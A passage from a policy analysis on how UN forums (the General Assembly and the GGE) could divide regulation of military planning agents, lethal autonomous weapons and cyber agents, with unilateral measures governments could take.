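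There is a good case for dividing the work like this because decision support needs different safeguards from weapons. The Assembly can also adopt a resolution by majority vote, so Russia couldn't block one alone. But its resolutions on such matters don't bind states, and the armies with the most advanced planning agents could ignore them.

The division works only if the Assembly produces rules. Until it does, the argument that another forum should handle planning agents justifies leaving them out of paragraph 25, but it doesn't show that anyone has dealt with them. An agent can also move easily from one forum's scope to the other's, since an army only has to remove the officer who approves its strikes. Both forums could use Lundgren and Wood's base definition of an autonomous system, so that the agent wouldn't then fall under an unrelated set of terms.

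Every forum might still leave out the cyber agent. The GGE can say that it isn't a lethal weapon, and diplomats working on military AI can leave it to the UN's separate talks on cyber security. Some of Dubber and Lazar's recommendations don't depend on any of these talks. A government can decide by itself not to give such agents to proxy groups, and it can make sure operators can run power stations and waterworks by hand.
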